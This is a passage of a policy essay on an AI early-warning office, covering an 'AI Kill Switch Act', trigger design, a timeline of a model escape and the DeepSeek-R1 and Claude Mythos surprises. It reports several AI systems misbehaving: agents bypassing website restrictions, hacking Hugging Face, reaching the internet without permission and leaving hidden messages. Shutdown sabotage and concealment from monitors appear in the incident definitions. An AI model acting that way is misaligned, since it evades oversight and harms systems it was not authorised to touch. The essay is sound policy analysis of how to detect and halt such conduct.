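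Unlike the Commerce Department, OpenAI published what had gone wrong and its conditions for restarting. But it set those conditions itself and judged whether it had met them. The procedure also didn't guarantee that governments would hear about incidents. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and that the Australian authorities learned of it only in September.

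OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a working stop function. At the average pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a model could take about 400 actions in two and a half hours but only one or two in 35 seconds. It could still take about 40 in the 15 minutes before an alert, so detection now takes longer than halting.

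### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill around the end of July that would give the government its own power to shut down AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut the system down.

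The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

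Covered incidents include sabotaging a shutdown, concealing something from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. They also include any case where a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. This category is very broad and could include the agent that hacked a gym's booking system.

The main problem for a warning office is that the emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred. The bill mentions "credible risk" in describing the gradual controls that companies might have to build, but not as grounds for an emergency order. The power therefore wouldn't have covered the June restriction, which Lieu uses to argue for the bill, because officials were acting on a loophole and had reported no such incident. The bill also excludes events during "structured testing", so lawyers could argue about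 whether it covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which grew out of a test.

Congress could fix this by allowing a short, limited order on strong evidence that an incident is about to happen. It would also need to consider who carries out the orders. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and almost all its senior career officials.

Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A separate Senate bill from Mark Warner would make the NSA's voluntary review of new models compulsory, according to Faegre Drinker.

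### Automatic triggers and review triggers

An automatic trigger starts an action as soon as a person or software detects an agreed sign. A review trigger requires a named person to decide by a deadline.

The obvious reason to make a trigger automatic is speed, since no official can keep up with an agent that acts several times a minute. It may matter just as much that an automatic trigger makes it harder to back out, because the action has already started. A company that agreed in January to stop at a certain threshold may find in June that stopping would mean giving up a product launch, and a minister may have promised voters that the AI industry will grow. OpenAI has proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at shared thresholds, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind rivals. But the proposal leaves the exact threshold open, according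 to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), so companies and governments have little to commit to yet.

One argument for review is that most alarms about rare dangers are false, and automatically shutting down a model that hospitals use could do more harm than the danger itself. People can also game a fixed trigger, just as they can game an indicator, and an attacker might deliberately set one off to disable a competitor's service. Finally, some cases won't fit a trigger's wording. For example, a trigger written in April 2026 would probably not have mentioned agents leaving each other messages in a file store.

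Stock exchanges have long used automatic triggers. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, because investors who saw a halt coming apparently rushed to sell first. A developer close to a threshold might similarly hurry to release its model.

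An action should be automatic when it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as pausing one training run for an hour. A more disruptive action, such as cutting off a model that millions of people use, should require a review. Every review also needs a default in case nobody answers. A good example is OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which the activity stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. The failed shutdown in September showed that automatic actions also need a human backup with a deadline.

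### One trigger, step by step

Suppose a government and its AI companies had agreed on this trigger: a frontier model reaches the internet without permission, and 30 minutes after the first alert its developer cannot confirm that the model has stopped. The table applies this trigger to the September incident. The times marked "actual" come from OpenAI's account, with "within 15 minutes" entered as 15 minutes. The other times are illustrative.

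| Time since the escape | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The model contacts an outside chatbot (actual) |
| 0:15 | The monitor raises an alert, but the automatic stop fails (actual) |
| 0:18 | A person at the company acknowledges the alert (actual) |
| 0:45 | The model is still running, so the company phones the watch office |
| 0:55 | The duty analyst has asked what the model can reach and whether other runs use the same filter, and phones the warning officer |
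| 1:15 | The warning officer sends the named official a half-page alert with three options |
| 2:15 | The official's deadline |
| 2:48 | Someone at the company stops the run by hand (actual) |

The first option is to wait for the company's report. The second is to ask every frontier developer to check for the same gap within 24 hours and to pause any run that has it. The third is to order this company to stop, if the law allows it.

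The official should choose the second option. The model had only asked a chatbot a question, so an order would be hard to justify, but other companies may filter their traffic the same way. This option needs no legal power and costs little, so it should also be the default. If the official hasn't replied by 2:15, the warning officer sends the request anyway.

Even with this preparation, the government would have decided only half an hour before the company's own staff ended the run. It shouldn't expect to stop a runaway model faster than the people operating it. It can do more for the other developers, who would otherwise have learned of the gap from the news about a week later. Their replies would arrive the next day, and the official would then decide whether to end the matter or ask for a wider pause. Any developer that paused could restart once government testers had tried the same escape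 and failed.

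## Judging whether the function works

Suppose every developer checks its filters after the official's request, and no other model escapes. We can't tell from that outcome alone whether the warning prevented an escape or none was coming.

Governments faced the same puzzle after 1 January 2000. Companies and agencies had spent roughly $300 billion repairing software that might have misread the new year, and very little went wrong. Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The rest may still have been needed, because Italy and South Korea also used software that others had already fixed.

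A warning office can make similar comparisons. If 30 of 100 hospitals ignore an alert, somebody should check later whether attackers got into a larger share of those 30 than of the other 70. The comparison is imperfect, since a hospital that ignores alerts probably has worse security anyway.

### Five measures

| Measure | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time gained | Days between the office's warning and the day the reader would otherwise have heard | Someone must estimate when the reader would have heard; the first news report is a reasonable stand-in |
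| Missed events | Events on a list agreed in advance that happened without a warning | The office can look better by shortening its list |
| False alarms | Warnings whose event did not happen in the stated period | The response may have prevented the event |
| Calibration | Whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time | It takes dozens of forecasts to tell |
| Changed decisions | Cases in which a reader did something different because of a warning | Readers may credit the office with decisions they had already made |

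An office can always miss fewer events by raising more alarms, so it should report the number of missed events together with the number of alarms. It should list apparent false alarms that led to action separately, because the action may have prevented the event. For these cases, it should look for other evidence that the danger was real. For example, police might find plans for the hospital attack on a suspect's computer.

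To measure changed decisions, the office could ask regular readers at the start of each month which AI decisions they expect to make and which way they are leaning.

### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an office makes three forecasts:

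| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The average is 0.31, worse than saying 50% every time, because of one confident mistake.

The score is much less helpful for rare events. In the hospital example, attacks come in 2% of quarters. An office that forecasts 0% every quarter would average 0.020. An office with the working indicator would forecast 14% when the indicator appears and about 0.5% otherwise, and would average 0.018. The scores are almost the same, although acting on the indicator would halve the government's costs.

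The office should therefore also forecast smaller questions that can be settled within a few months, such as whether an open-weight model will pass a certain cyber test by June. Forty such forecasts a year would soon show which analysts are overconfident, though a good record on them wouldn't prove that an analyst is good at judging catastrophes.

### Exercises, planted signals and outside review

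An exercise can show whether the minister's deputy answers the phone and whether the minister has the legal power everyone assumed she had. But the participants all know that something is about to happen, so the exercise doesn't test whether the office would have noticed the danger.

Planted signals can test whether a warning office notices what it should. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Testers could send a warning office a realistic but false incident report that matches one of its indicators, and time how long the report takes to reach the warning officer. If the office caught 9 of 12 such reports, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so a useful estimate would take several years of tests. The results would also cover only the kinds of signals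 the testers thought of.

Planted signals can be dangerous. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens of the North American air defence command, and fighter aircraft took off before officers established that it was false. A senior official must know about each test and stop it before anyone outside the office acts.

Outside reviewers can judge whether the office reasoned well from the information it had, but they usually know what happened next, which can bias their judgment. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told an outcome thought it had been much more predictable than those who weren't told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. A fairer review would give outsiders the office's files as they stood on a dozen past dates,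 some just before a surprise and some from quiet periods, without revealing which was which.

### A rule for looking back

DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 both came as surprises, which makes them useful tests. In hindsight, anyone can assemble a convincing trail of clues to either. To limit this bias, the test below uses only the sample indicators for a foreign breakthrough and for widely available attack capability. It counts only public evidence from before each surprise, and also checks for other occasions since 2023 when the same indicator seemed to appear.

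| Indicator | Did it appear beforehand? | How early |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | | |
| One site receives far more chips and power than its known customers need | Partly | About 20 months |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and move to the same project | No | – |
| A new foreign model matches the best ones using much less computing | Yes | 25 days |
| **Claude Mythos** | | |
| A closed model completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network | No | – |
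| An open-weight model does the same | No | – |
| Unskilled criminals carry out attacks that used to need experts | Arguably | About 7 months |

The rule doesn't fully remove hindsight, because anyone who writes indicators in late 2026 already knows both stories. A list written in 2023 would probably have done worse.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023. That May, the Chinese business site 36Kr reported that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with over 10,000 advanced AI chips. This was odd for a hedge fund and should have put it on a watch list, but the other companies had that many chips too and didn't produce DeepSeek's R1.

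The indicator about researchers was misleading. DeepSeek hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities, many of them unknown to American analysts. It also kept publishing detailed papers, including one from February 2024 that described the training method it later used for R1.

DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. On 20 November, DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that it said beat OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests, but it didn't disclose how much computing the model used. On 26 December, it released V3, which performed about as well as leading American models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run. Under the sample indicator, V3's release should have triggered the alarm that day.

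Some people noticed DeepSeek early. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis praised DeepSeek's V2 paper in the spring of 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with the company's founder that November. Investors mostly ignored V3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to that point. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

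An office that trusted developers' own claims would have raised several other alarms. Baidu said in October 2023 that its new model was as good as GPT-4, SenseTime made a similar claim in April 2024, and Moonshot and Alibaba both announced reasoning models in November 2024. None of these caused a shock comparable to DeepSeek's. Even if only one alarm in five is right, that is enough to justify a cheap response, such as having a government laboratory test the model. DeepSeek's V3 was free to download, but the American testing center didn't publish an evaluation of the company's models until September 2025.

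For DeepSeek, the main thing missing was synthesis. An office could have explained in December that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the chips themselves, and that training costs had been falling quickly for years. That might have calmed investors, and Nvidia's shares did reach a new high by the end of June. It is less clear that officials would have acted. The Biden administration had 25 days left when DeepSeek released V3, and the most obvious decision, whether to restrict sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China, came only in April.

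### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

The sample indicators did badly. The one about criminals arguably appeared in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a person with little technical skill had used Claude to write and sell ransomware. But the one about a simulated attack on a "well-defended" network wasn't met even by Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, but the network had no active defenders.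 The indicator would therefore have given the office no warning about the most important cyber model yet, and without the words "well-defended" it would have given one only when the institute tested Mythos.

With hindsight, it is easy to find a better trail of evidence. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known security flaws. On 5 February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. On 6 March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how the same model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. In several hundred attempts, it turned only two of them into working attacks, and those worked only with some of the browser's protections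 removed. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that this gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and Mythos largely closed it a month later.

AI had been passing hacking milestones for some time before Mythos. A Google system found an unknown flaw in the widely used SQLite database in late 2024, and an AI system from the company XBOW topped an American ranking of bug hunters in mid-2025. An office watching for "AI finds unknown flaws in important software" would have issued its first warning 17 months before Mythos, followed by several more. Requiring hundreds of flaws would have reduced these to one warning, two months before Mythos, but nobody had a reason to choose that number in advance.

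The government didn't depend on indicators, because Anthropic told it about the model. Politico, as relayed by Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, reported confidential briefings of the vice president, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff from late February into March. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, drawing on the same reporting, says officials knew of the model in February. These dates are plausible, because Anthropic says it briefed senior officials before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. On 29 March Axios reported a private warning from Anthropic that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". Nobody can score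 that forecast, because it gives no number and doesn't define "large-scale".

Senior officials therefore had about five weeks' notice, but many of the people who had to act got none. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Two weeks later CISA, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, still couldn't use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to a June report by Defense One (2026), the agency had received full access only about a week earlier, and the White House still hadn't set clear rules for using the model. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state agency, sent out its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April, three weeks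 after the announcement, and gave the wrong date for the announcement.

Disagreements also slowed the response. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reported that Bessent thought the national cyber director was moving too slowly, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as politically sensitive for officials because of the administration's continuing fight with Anthropic. The president called off an executive order hours before he was due to sign it in May. He signed one in June, but the government still restricted the model ten days later.

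Anthropic's credibility was another obstacle. PBS's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said people should always ask whether the company's warnings were a tactic, though he thought they should take this one seriously. Some researchers had technical doubts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, described tests in which small, free models detected several of the same flaws, but only after researchers had pointed them to the right code. AISI's results support Anthropic. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that by mid-May a newer version had taken over the simulated company network in 6 of 10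 attempts and completed a second simulation that the original had failed to complete.

The government's main problem in this case was therefore slow action. Officials had the information but took weeks to pass it on. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* instead blames collection, arguing that the government has no reliable way to understand new abilities as they emerge. That is a fair description of the system overall, since officials would have known much less if Anthropic had stayed silent.

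### Did anyone need a warning office?

There is a good argument that both events surprised only people who weren't paying attention. AISI had tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. Morgan Adamski, formerly executive director of US Cyber Command, said in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) that observers had been expecting a model like Mythos for some time. When some readers dismissed the February news about Opus 4.6 as advertising, a former vulnerability researcher replied that specialists did not think it was a joke, in a comment published by Willison (2026). Before Mythos came out, the government had already begun planning to test new models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On this view, free trackers and newsletters already provide the warning, and another office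 would only repeat it.

The argument is strongest for Mythos, where one more warning would have added little. But it relies on knowing afterwards who was right. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. An official reading forecasts in 2022 would have had trouble telling which ones to believe.

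The people who noticed also had no duty to tell anyone. Defense One reported that NSA analysts were "casually chatting" about Mythos after its announcement. An office with a warning officer and a prepared list of contacts could have spent March getting CISA access to the model and briefing the banks. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) makes a similar point about the June restriction, when government and industry had no shared set of facts.

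Hersman expects the next such moment to come in biology, where companies and the government have no established way to share information. In 2025, models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, though the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Horizon notes that many people doubt such a moment is near. This disagreement offers a better test of the warning function than either past case, because nobody knows yet who is right. A government could publish its biological indicators now, with a probability for each and the decision each would prompt, and have outsiders score them at the end of 2027.
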